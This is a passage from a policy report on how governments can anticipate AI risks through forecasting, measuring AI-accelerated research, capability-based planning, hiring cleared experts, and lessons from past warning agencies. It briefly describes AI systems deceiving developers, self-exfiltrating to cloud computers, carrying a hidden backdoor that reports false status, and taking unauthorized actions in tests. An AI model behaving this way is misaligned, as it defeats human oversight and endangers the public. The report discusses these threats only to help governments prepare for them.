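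The tournament is best known for the claim that superforecasters did about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material, which the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported in 2013. Such claims rest on a comparison between the project's best method of combining forecasts and a prediction market in which analysts with security clearances traded on the same questions. Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, point out that the analysts' market had little trading and that the project's own prediction market did about as well. Much of the advantage therefore came from the way the project combined forecasts, which an intelligence agency could adopt without replacing its analysts.

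AI systems have since become good at this work. Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters statistically tied with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on questions that ran on the forecasting platform Metaculus from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. A government could now have AI forecasters answer hundreds of questions every day for much less than a human panel would cost. It should still keep some human forecasters, because AI systems trained on similar data may all make the same mistake.

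Tournaments work best on questions that resolve soon and often. They provide little evidence of anyone's skill at forecasting rare disasters or events ten years away, because too few such questions have resolved. One workaround is to divide a large question into smaller ones. Nobody can score "Will AI make cyberattacks much worse?" soon enough to be useful, but forecasters could predict whether an open-weight model will complete The Last Ones, a simulated network from UK AISI, in at least half its attempts by June 2027.

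### Scenario exercises

Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario exercise with five steps: name a threat, write a plausible story about it, work out how officials would detect it, work out how they would prevent or respond to it, and record what the government can't do. The exercise doesn't produce a date or a probability for the threat.

In a 2024 story about loss of control, AI assistants first speed up a company's research by two to three times, and the next generation speeds it up tenfold. Staff can't tell whether the new model is deceiving them, but the company uses it anyway because it fears a less cautious rival. The first speedup was an assumption at the time. An exercise in 2026 could begin roughly there, because METR has since estimated that one company is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

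The Canadian government has used the method too, in a workshop on AI scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the workshop changed any policy, a common problem with scenario exercises. Unlike forecasts, these workshops are not scored for accuracy. Organizers could at least record which gaps the participants found and check a year later whether a named official had closed them.

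The choice of scenarios can also bias the result. Of the 15 scenarios that the US government used to plan for national emergencies in the 2000s, 12 concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities leaned heavily towards terrorism. The scenarios continued to shape plans long after the threats had changed. People can also easily mistake a detailed scenario for a likely one.

### When AI speeds up AI research

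All four methods can miss a change in the speed of progress. A good candidate for a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the risk arrives, is how much AI helps AI researchers. If a developer's models start doing more of its research, better models and their dangerous abilities should arrive sooner. If a company doubled its speed, an eight-month doubling time would fall to four months, and nine-month-old reports about its models would be out of date by a factor of 4.8 instead of 2.2.

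Companies can measure this in several ways, some much better than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Results varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing the software that runs models for users. OpenAI wants the law to require AI labs to track and publish such figures.

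Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easier than measuring the effect, but much less reliable. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

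Experiments can measure how much a new model speeds up research without relying on opinions. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, and it didn't measure how people do without AI. A government testing center could repeat the experiment with each new model.

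### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the most detailed outside look at this indicator so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, though Anthropic withheld a few items it thought too sensitive. They also held about 15 interviews and used Anthropic's models for free in the analysis. This work was separate from that of the six METR evaluators whom Anthropic later brought in.

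METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

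Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence for a doubling. METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

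METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this estimate very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found no sign that a shortage of data, compute or ideas would slow progress over the next 12 months, although its view of those limits had changed several times during the work.

Including unreleased models changed the result. An earlier estimate of 1.7 that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model left out the newest internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models can still make a case that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. A government with access only to released models would be in the same position.

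Readers outside the company can't check much of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could reveal only that Anthropic had made cuts and which conclusions depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from rivals, but not from officials with security clearances. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the evidence.

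Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the report with a private version and other internal data, and said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

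METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because of a flawed staff survey.

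Anthropic let outsiders examine its data and publish a criticism of its report, which few companies have done. Even so, an official who relied on the August report would have had too low an estimate for almost three months. Governments should receive the indicators they depend on more often than every three months, and not only from the company.

### How past forecasts turned out

Few forecasts about AI are precise enough to score. The table includes some that are, and two that show why scoring is difficult.

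| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: 2.3% to 8.6% chance of AI officially winning gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | Google's system did so | Too slow |
| Most virologists surveyed: no model will surpass a top virology team until after 2030 | o3 matched such a team by 2025 | Too slow |
| METR's seven-month doubling time, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025): about 3 hours by February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours (interval 5 to 61) | Too slow |
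| AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt: AI will speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast | Probably too slow |
| Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2023: AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026 | No such attack is publicly known, but in 2025 developers could not rule out that their models would help a novice | Unclear |
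| *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress | Research at Anthropic sped up sooner than in the scenario, but AI handled much shorter tasks in real work | Mixed |

The Olympiad forecasts have Brier scores of 0.84 to 0.95, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. A single event can't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since things with an 8.6% chance should happen about once in 12 tries. But the other forecasting errors that can be scored also underestimated the speed of progress. These errors don't prove that forecasters generally expect progress to be too slow, because the sample is small and people remember surprises better than forecasts that came true.

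The third forecast would have been more accurate with a doubling time of four months instead of seven. The result would have been seven to eight hours, which is within METR's interval for Opus 4.6. In early 2025 METR already had some evidence that growth had sped up since 2024, so a careful analyst could have published forecasts for both doubling times and told officials to plan for the faster growth.

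Amodei warned about what AI could enable, so the absence of an attack doesn't refute his warning. Officials who ask for forecasts can avoid this problem by specifying in advance which test result will show that the forecast was right.

### What the UK's risk assessment leaves out

Governments also have formal systems for ranking future dangers, but AI fits them poorly. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, the classified basis of its public risk register, rates each risk by likelihood and impact. Mengesha and colleagues write that the assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

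The government has since lengthened the assessment period for some risks. The *National Risk Register 2023* still assessed malicious risks, such as terrorism, over two years, but assessed others over five. A cyberattack by criminals using AI would therefore fall under the two-year period, while an accidental loss of control over an AI system should fall under the five-year one. The public register puts all risks with a likelihood below 0.2% over the period into one band, so readers can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

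Two years is not especially short for AI, since the length of tasks that models can complete would grow 64-fold in that time if it doubled every four months. The likelihood rule is a bigger problem. To exclude a risk as rarer than 1 in 100,000 a year, officials need good reason to believe it is that rare, but for a kind of event that has never happened, they have neither a record of past cases nor a tested model. They may treat the lack of precedent as evidence of safety. Some published forecasts put the likelihood of severe AI risks far above that threshold.

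The register also classifies AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than as a possible sudden emergency. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that Britain's only active route for preparing for an AI emergency is the National Capabilities Assessment, which tests how well the government could respond to crises in general. In 2026 it covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, but no department is responsible for working out which of them an AI crisis would require.

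### Preparing without a date

Mengesha and colleagues recommend capability-based planning, which doesn't rank risks by likelihood. In one of their examples, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can still ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would let them shut the computers down.

The method pairs each of 65 capabilities with each of 28 scenarios. A capability is an action applied to a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. The scenarios cover loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks, and planners choose them to be as different as possible. For every pair, raters answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether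 the response would fail without it. They then score the capability's effectiveness and side effects.

Governments can use the results to choose capabilities that fit their priorities. A cautious government might want those that help in many scenarios and rarely do harm. In the trial, coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top on that measure. But coordinating institutions was rated able to stop a crisis in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing models already in use. All but one of the 13 capabilities rated had to be prepared in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government that had built half of them might have gained very little. The numbers are only illustrative because they rest on so few ratings.

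The method needs less forecasting than a risk register, but it still needs some. To judge whether officials could use a capability in time, raters must guess how quickly a crisis would develop. Weighting every scenario equally is also a kind of forecast, because adding five cyber scenarios to the list would make cyber defenses look more valuable. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that weighting the scenarios differently would bring back the prediction problem they want to avoid. Their scenarios also fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress.

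The method also doesn't tell officials when to start building defenses, which its proponents concede is a real limit. Officials need to know how long a defense takes to build and the earliest date they might plausibly need it. They shouldn't plan around the median forecast, because the danger would then arrive before the defenses were ready half the time. For example, a new power to shut down data centers might take 24 months to put into law, and openly released models might follow the best closed ones by four to nine months. If officials waited until a closed model showed the dangerous ability, the power would arrive 15 to 20 months after anyone could download a model with that ability.

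## Paying for, hiring and clearing technical staff

Governments have to hire staff long before a crisis. A US agency that decides today to hire an AI engineer for top-secret work may wait more than a year before that person can open a classified file. Meanwhile, an AI company can offer the engineer several times the salary.

### Who the work requires

A government needs at least six kinds of people to anticipate risks from AI:

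- Machine learning engineers get the best performance out of a model. Without them, testers may set too low a token limit or use poor tools, and conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.
- Cybersecurity specialists build the simulated networks that models attack. They can also tell a real break-in from a shortcut that only looks like one.
- Biologists, chemists and nuclear weapons experts judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker. An engineer can see that the answer is detailed, but not that it leaves out the hardest step.
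- Threat analysts know which foreign services and criminal groups want a given ability. A testing center without them can describe the ability but can't say who is likely to use it.
- Forecasters and statisticians estimate when an ability will spread and how far to trust a result from ten attempts.
- Officials who understand both the tests and the government explain the results to the people who run hospitals and power grids. Without them, nobody may act on a finding.

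People who know two of these fields well are the hardest to find. Officials and outside experts interviewed for *Building AI Surge Capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Cambridge ERA, 2025) described a shortage of government staff who understand both AI and biology, or both AI and cybersecurity. Specialists from different fields can work together, but they usually need longer than a crisis lasts to learn each other's technical language.

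Agencies also need recruiters who can recognize a good candidate. Some strong AI researchers have only a bachelor's degree, so a standard federal hiring filter may reject them. The US government also doesn't know which AI experts it already employs. Federal auditors found in 2023 that the Pentagon had trouble identifying its own AI workforce, and the institute's interviewees knew of no complete list of AI security experts with clearances. The institute therefore wants every agency to start by making such a list.

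### What the American and British centers can spend

| | US center (CAISI, later CAISSI) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Slightly over 20 in November 2025 | More than 100 technical staff by mid-2026, plus policy and operations staff |
| Pay | General federal scale, which stopped at $195,200 in 2025 | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 for technical jobs advertised in 2025 |
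| Computing | Its own servers, which can run large open models | Priority access, promised in 2023, to the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol |

Published comparisons of the American and British budgets differ because only one includes a loan to the American center. The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) uses that figure and puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer adds $5 million, half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, and puts the British budget at almost six times the $15 million total. The two comparisons imply similar British budgets, about $80 million and almost $90 million. The sixfold gap better reflects what each body could spend in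 2026, but the American center can't count on the loan after it runs out.

The staff figures are harder to reconcile. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times the American center's staff, while the ratio from the table is about five to one. The American center may have grown after November 2025, or the sources may count different jobs. The center is small enough that losing a few people matters. In October 2026, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

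A larger budget would help mostly by paying for people. UK AISI and a security company spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network. At the median prices the institute reported, the 23 completed runs of two OpenAI models on the network used only about $7,000 worth of tokens. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the American center could use more resources to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". A House bill would give the center $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor thinks it will need closer to $100 million.

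### How large the pay gap is

The best-paid researchers at frontier AI companies earn more than $1 million a year, and some earn more than $10 million, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The lower figure is about five times the top of the general federal pay scale. The American center's entire annual appropriation would pay for ten researchers at $1 million each, or one at $10 million.

The pay gap is smaller for new graduates but still large. *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes an invented candidate named Maya. A mid-tier technology company offers her a salary of $145,000, 2.6 times the $55,000 advertised for a Pentagon data science job, plus shares and a signing bonus. Five weeks after applying to the Pentagon, she has heard nothing, and she takes the company job. The example illustrates how slow hiring makes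 the problem of low pay worse, since some people would accept less money to work on national security if the government made them an offer in time. It doesn't show how many graduates turn down government work.

At recent exchange rates, the top salary UK AISI advertises is close to the top of the American pay scale. Low federal pay therefore can't be the whole reason the American center is so much smaller, though AI companies tend to pay less in London than in San Francisco.

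### Where the months go

A recruit for classified work in the US government has to get through four steps:

1. **Appointment.** Ordinary federal hiring involves a public advertisement and a formal ranking of applicants. Special hiring authorities let agencies skip much of this, but they still routinely take three to six months.
2. **Ethics review.** Government lawyers check whether the recruit's shares, other income or outside job conflict with the work. The time depends on what the recruit owns.
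3. **Security clearance.** Investigators interview the recruit's relatives, neighbors and colleagues. A Secret clearance takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often close to a year or more.
4. **Onboarding.** The agency issues a badge and a computer and provides training, which normally takes a few weeks.

If each step begins only after the previous one ends, the process takes more than nine months at best and can take over a year and a half. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow to more than 20 times as long in 18 months. An expert who left a frontier company at the start would arrive with outdated knowledge of what its models can do.

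Agencies can save time by doing some of the steps at the same time. They can also save several months by granting an interim clearance after a first review, but some agencies restrict interim holders so much that those staff can do little useful work. People who already hold a clearance may wait weeks or months when they change agencies, partly because agencies judge past drug use differently. This matters for recruits from California, where marijuana is legal under state law.

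Faster processing wouldn't help experts who are not US citizens, because they can't get a clearance. Most people in the United States with doctoral-level AI skills were born abroad, and many are not citizens. Noncitizens could still build unclassified tests, so an agency that requires a clearance for every job excludes experts it could employ.

The Institute for Law & AI identifies three hiring authorities as the most useful for bringing in experts for short periods:

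| Route | Who is eligible | Speed | Pay | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers | Three to six months, sometimes a year | The agency and the lending employer divide the cost as they choose | Excludes staff of for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company staff | Potentially fast, but internal reviews can slow it | Up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or unpaid | The expert can't do work that regular employees do |
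| Schedule A, for a critical hiring need | Anyone | Possibly days or a couple of weeks | Federal scale | 60 days in any 12 months |

The fastest hiring route provides the shortest appointment, and it doesn't shorten the wait for a security clearance. An agency that first used it during a crisis could hire an excellent engineer within two weeks who still lacked the clearance to see the evidence.

### Rules on company shares

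AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become fully theirs, over several years. Federal criminal law forbids officials to take a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or outside employer. A grant of shares can create a conflict even before any of them vest. Few people would give up several years' worth of shares to work in government for six weeks.

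An agency can ease some of the rules by designating a recruit a "special government employee", who may work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Unlike most federal employees, the recruit can keep their regular company salary for those days. The criminal ban still applies, so a Google engineer with Google shares could probably help the Energy Department secure a laboratory's computers, but couldn't evaluate Google's next model without a waiver.

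These personal restrictions generally don't apply to contractors, though their employers must not use the work to gain an unfair advantage for later contracts. Contractors also can't make decisions on the government's behalf, and an agency that hires them still needs its own experts to judge their advice.

### Two American hiring drives

The Biden administration's October 2023 executive order on AI started an "AI Talent Surge". By April 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people for AI jobs and supporting jobs, and expected to hire 94 more by the summer, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*. Few of these hires would have tested frontier models, since the surge covered the whole government.

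The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people that year for an AI Corps. The Institute for Law & AI reports that several have since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave with pay. The administration also closed 18F, a federal software team, and turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service. The government lost more than 16,500 IT staff between President Trump's return to office and May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*.

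In December 2025, the administration began hiring again through the US Tech Force, which recruits mostly young technologists for two years. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, screens applicants once and sends the same list to many agencies. By mid-April 2026 it had sent agencies more than 700 names. The first two lists had 353 candidates for software engineering jobs and 201 for data science, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. That month the office also began recruiting cybersecurity specialists, because agencies had asked for them.

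Shared lists sped up the search for candidates more than the steps that followed. In May, Tech Force had hired about 200 people, but only about 10 had started work. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* reports that about 60 had started by June and about 500 by November, half the goal of 1,000. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained about lengthy onboarding. Another official was temporarily placed on leave after saying publicly that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult.

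The 500 recruits equal about 3% of the technology staff the government lost. They could help agencies fix vulnerable systems, but few people at the start of their careers can design a test for a frontier model. Nobody can yet tell how many will stay, because the first two-year terms don't end until 2028.

### How Britain recruited from AI companies

UK AISI has focused on recruiting senior people. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. According to UK AISI, its interim director is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Having leaders from both AI companies and government helps with the translation problem.

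The institute says its special structure lets it "operate like a startup". It can also offer researchers the chance to test unreleased models from several rival developers, which no single company can. DSIT (2026), the institute's parent department, says in its annual report that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and grown to over 100 technical staff. This is good evidence that a government can attract such people without matching the best company salaries. However, the total doesn't show how long they stay, because an institute that replaced half its engineers every year could report the same number.

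### A reserve of outside experts

Even a well-funded center can't employ a specialist for every possible crisis. It can fill the gaps with surge capacity, meaning outside experts who can enter government service within days. In 2021, the NSCAI, a commission Congress set up to study AI and national security, proposed a part-time civilian reserve for digital work. The Institute for Law & AI and its coauthors have since designed a reserve specifically for AI emergencies.

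They imagine seven crises that could happen within two to five years:

- A company releases a model that works out secret gaps in American satellite coverage from public information.
- A military warning system raises false alarms and skips the required human check.
- A foreign state activates a hidden flaw in AI that defends the power grid.
- An American spying agent escapes during a test and copies itself around the world.
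- Hackers steal and publish the weights of a model that is good at biological design.
- An attacker uses a jailbroken model to make and release a new pathogen.
- A drug company's AI agent designs a poison and looks for people to put it in a reservoir.

In the power grid case, operators see unexplained changes in the flow of power, but the AI reports that all is well. Switching the AI off would weaken the grid's defenses while an attack might be under way. The experts would search the logs, try to find what triggers the hidden behavior, and check whether other infrastructure has the same flaw. They would also design a way for humans to take over, and help to replace the system without cutting off the power.

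Members of the reserve would get their clearances when they joined and stay in their ordinary jobs until the government called them. They would serve as special government employees, with job protections like those of military reservists. They would train together perhaps twice a year, because outsiders who have never worked together may not know who is in charge. A Top Secret clearance costs an agency more than $5,000, so clearing 200 reservists would cost at least $1 million, a tenth of CAISSI's annual appropriation.

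The Office of Personnel Management could create a hiring authority for the reserve under Schedule A. The institute prefers a new law, because only Congress can provide money and allow higher pay. It also suggests signing contracts in advance with organizations that employ suitable experts. Creating such a contract can take many months, but an agency can then place an order under it within weeks, or at worst one to two months. Of these options, only a reserve whose members already hold clearances is likely to deliver people within days.

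Groups with different politics have proposed reserves of technical staff. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, calls for a part-time Tech Force Reserve and a special authority to hire "Highly Qualified AI Experts". ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* recommends that Congress pass a law creating a reserve of experts with clearances. It contrasts this with a surge provision in a presidential memorandum, which a later president could cancel.

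### Whether employers would let them go

In a crisis, an AI expert's employer will often want to keep them just when the government needs them. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, either side can end an assignment at any time, so a university could agree to lend a researcher and then withdraw the offer when the crisis comes. One expert told the institute that academics struggle to get leave for government service even in normal times.

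The problem would be worse in some crises than in others. If hackers stole one company's weights, every other developer would want to keep its security staff, whereas most AI companies could spare a few people for a month if a foreign state attacked the power grid. The Pentagon already screens its reserve for people whose civilian jobs are essential in an emergency. An AI reserve could do the same by asking each company which experts it could release and leaving out those who would run the company's own emergency response.

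The government could also recruit more reservists than it expects to need. If only one in three could come when called, it would need 150 to get 50. Universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers could supply many of them, and staff at the research centers often have clearances already. But good evaluators are scarce, and they might be busy when the government needs them. METR, for example, already has staff working inside AI companies.

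The choice of agency would also affect recruitment. Several researchers at frontier companies told the institute that they and their colleagues would be less likely to join a program run by the Department of Homeland Security, because they objected to some of its work and considered it bureaucratic.

These obstacles make a reserve less dependable, but it is still worth funding, because even 20 extra experts would double the staff of a center the size of CAISI in 2025. The larger limitation is that a reserve responds only after somebody has noticed a crisis, and can't do the daily testing that provides early warning. Governments could get more from reservists by also having them review classified tests during their training weeks, when their employers don't urgently need them.

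### Industry recruits and the risk of capture

People from AI companies know how developers train their models and where problems are likely to be. They may also share their former colleagues' views or hope to return to the industry. The Tech Force makes both more likely. Its partner companies nominate employees for temporary government jobs and help the program's young recruits find private work afterwards, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. The 37 partners include OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but not Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*.

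The managers whom companies lend to the Tech Force take unpaid leave but keep the unvested shares they have earned, an arrangement the Justice Department approved. Few managers would come if they had to give up the shares, but keeping them means that part of their future wealth still depends on the company they came from. A manager who decides which models count as dangerous would have far more opportunity to favor an AI developer than one who modernizes housing records.

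Barring recruits from work on their former employer's models is a sensible first step, but it leaves a conflict of interest, because someone with shares in one developer also gains when a rival's model gets a bad result. Permanent staff who test models should therefore sell their shares in all the developers. Short-term recruits who keep their shares could do work that doesn't require judging a particular model, such as building simulated networks, training staff or helping infrastructure companies.

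The British experience suggests that people who have worked in industry can still criticize it. Some of UK AISI's leaders had worked at OpenAI, but the institute still reported that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorized actions in simulations. It also publishes many of its results, which makes favoritism easier to notice. Industry ties can also count against officials. In April 2026, the White House removed a former Anthropic researcher who had run CAISI for four days, partly out of hostility to the company, according to Transformer. Candidates who expect the same treatment may not apply.

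### Using AI to extend a small staff

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that the US government should use more AI. Vaintrob, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, expects AI to create problems faster than officials can handle them with current methods. The paper suggests, for example, that NIST could use AI to test new models quickly. It also warns that a government that adopts AI too slowly now may adopt it carelessly in a crisis, without time to test it. As a "safety net" for that case, outside organizations could lend agencies emergency teams of AI experts.

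AI is already good enough to do some of the work, such as sorting incident reports, searching foreign research papers and reading the records of long tests. The best AI forecasters recently tied with a team of professionals. AI is worse at deciding what to test, as METR found when it had models design evaluations. The AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion also made frequent mistakes.

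Ordinary office use of AI has so far saved less time than a small center would need. In a civil service survey, 57% of staff at DSIT said AI tools saved them an hour or more a week, against 27% across the civil service. If 57 people in a team of 100 each saved exactly one hour, the team would gain the equivalent of about one and a half full-time employees. Many probably save more, and software developers may save much more, but people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

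Adopting AI also requires some of the technical staff it is supposed to replace. Vaintrob lists scarce technical talent among the reasons governments adopt AI slowly, since agencies need experts to choose products, test them and connect them to old systems. An agency that relies on one company's model may also find it harder to oversee that company. For example, if CAISSI used one OpenAI model to review another's behavior in a test, the two might share blind spots.

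A testing center can reduce this risk by using models from several developers, including open models on its own servers, where no company can withdraw them or see the questions. Staff should also read a random sample of the test records that the AI marked as harmless. If the AI missed something serious in six of 200 sampled records, its error rate is around 3%, and staff can decide whether that is low enough for the danger they are testing for.

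## What earlier warning agencies teach

An agency can have good staff and enough money and still fail to warn of a threat. Since the 1940s, the US government has set up agencies to detect foreign nuclear tests, advise Congress about new technology, spot disease outbreaks and track terrorists. Some collected their own evidence, while others had to ask for it. Their access to decision-makers also varied, from reaching the president within days to struggling to get anyone's attention.

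### The Soviet bomb of 1949

In September 1947, Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, assigned the Army Air Forces to detect atomic explosions anywhere in the world. An explosion in the open air releases radioactive particles that wind can carry for thousands of miles. The Air Force, which became independent that month, fitted weather planes with paper filters to catch the particles on routine flights over the North Pacific. Nobody told the crews what the filters were for. The Navy tested rainwater, and other stations monitored for sound waves and tremors.

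About 1,300 people worked on the network, according to Northrup and Rock, two participants who later wrote a secret account of it for the CIA's journal. The program's leaders sought $30 million for research in fiscal 1949, but the Pentagon's research board cut this to $12 million and then to $6 million. The board's atomic energy committee, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, would pay for little besides debris collection and considered sound detection unpromising.

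The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949. On September 3, a plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter that gave 85 radioactive counts a minute, above the alert threshold of 50. The threshold had been 100 until August 1. The first filter would not have triggered an alert at that level, but a second filter from the same plane, which gave 153, would have. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. Over the next two weeks, planes made 92 special flights and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Several laboratories analyzed the debris independently and dated it to late August. President Truman announced the Soviet test on September 23.

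The network nearly lost its research money in the meantime. In mid-September, the Pentagon's research board ordered it to stop spending, on the advice of a panel set up that spring. The Air Force persuaded the board's chairman to reverse the order because of what the planes had just found.

The forecasters did much worse. An estimate the CIA issued five days before the test gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). On September 9, the agency's director told Truman that the radioactivity probably came from an atomic explosion in Asia (Burr 2019, *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*). Yet on September 20, the agency's analysts issued another paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, as Burr (2009) found in the declassified files.

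The analysts had based their forecast mainly on the Soviet Union's uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the country had little good ore, so the analysts assumed it could run only a small reactor. They then used the pace of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, to estimate how long the remaining steps would take.

The analysts had evidence against this view. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, roughly a hundred times the rate of American production. The only plausible use for so much was to extract uranium metal from ore, and it would have been enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts trusted the geology and concluded that the Soviet program couldn't be that large. Steury suggests that, as scientists, they may have been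 uncomfortable with information from spies. They also gave the subject little attention. None of the roughly 80 estimates their office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

The United States could detect the Soviet bomb without understanding the Soviet program. It needed only wind, planes with filters and good laboratories, and the planes could fly over the ocean without Soviet permission. But this method could detect only a bomb that already existed. An accurate forecast would have given the United States years to adjust its military plans, which it instead rewrote in a hurry in 1950.

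Tests of AI models similarly detect abilities that already exist, though often before many people can use them. Even an excellent testing center may be poor at forecasting what the next generation of models will be able to do. Officials also shouldn't delay building a detection system because forecasters think the danger is years away. The Air Force's network was running routinely by the spring of 1949. If the Pentagon had timed it to be ready for a bomb in 1953, the planes would have missed the Soviet test.

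### Congress's own technology office

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, largely because members felt that the president's agencies had all the experts. The law required OTA to provide "early indications" of the good and bad effects of new technology.

A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Committee chairs or the board could request a study, and the director could start one only after consulting the board. Staff then gathered evidence, brought in outside experts and set out the options, usually without recommending one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes OTA as having stronger legal powers than most advisory bodies. Executive agencies had to give it information on request, and its board could issue subpoenas. But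 the law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so it had to rely on other people's measurements.

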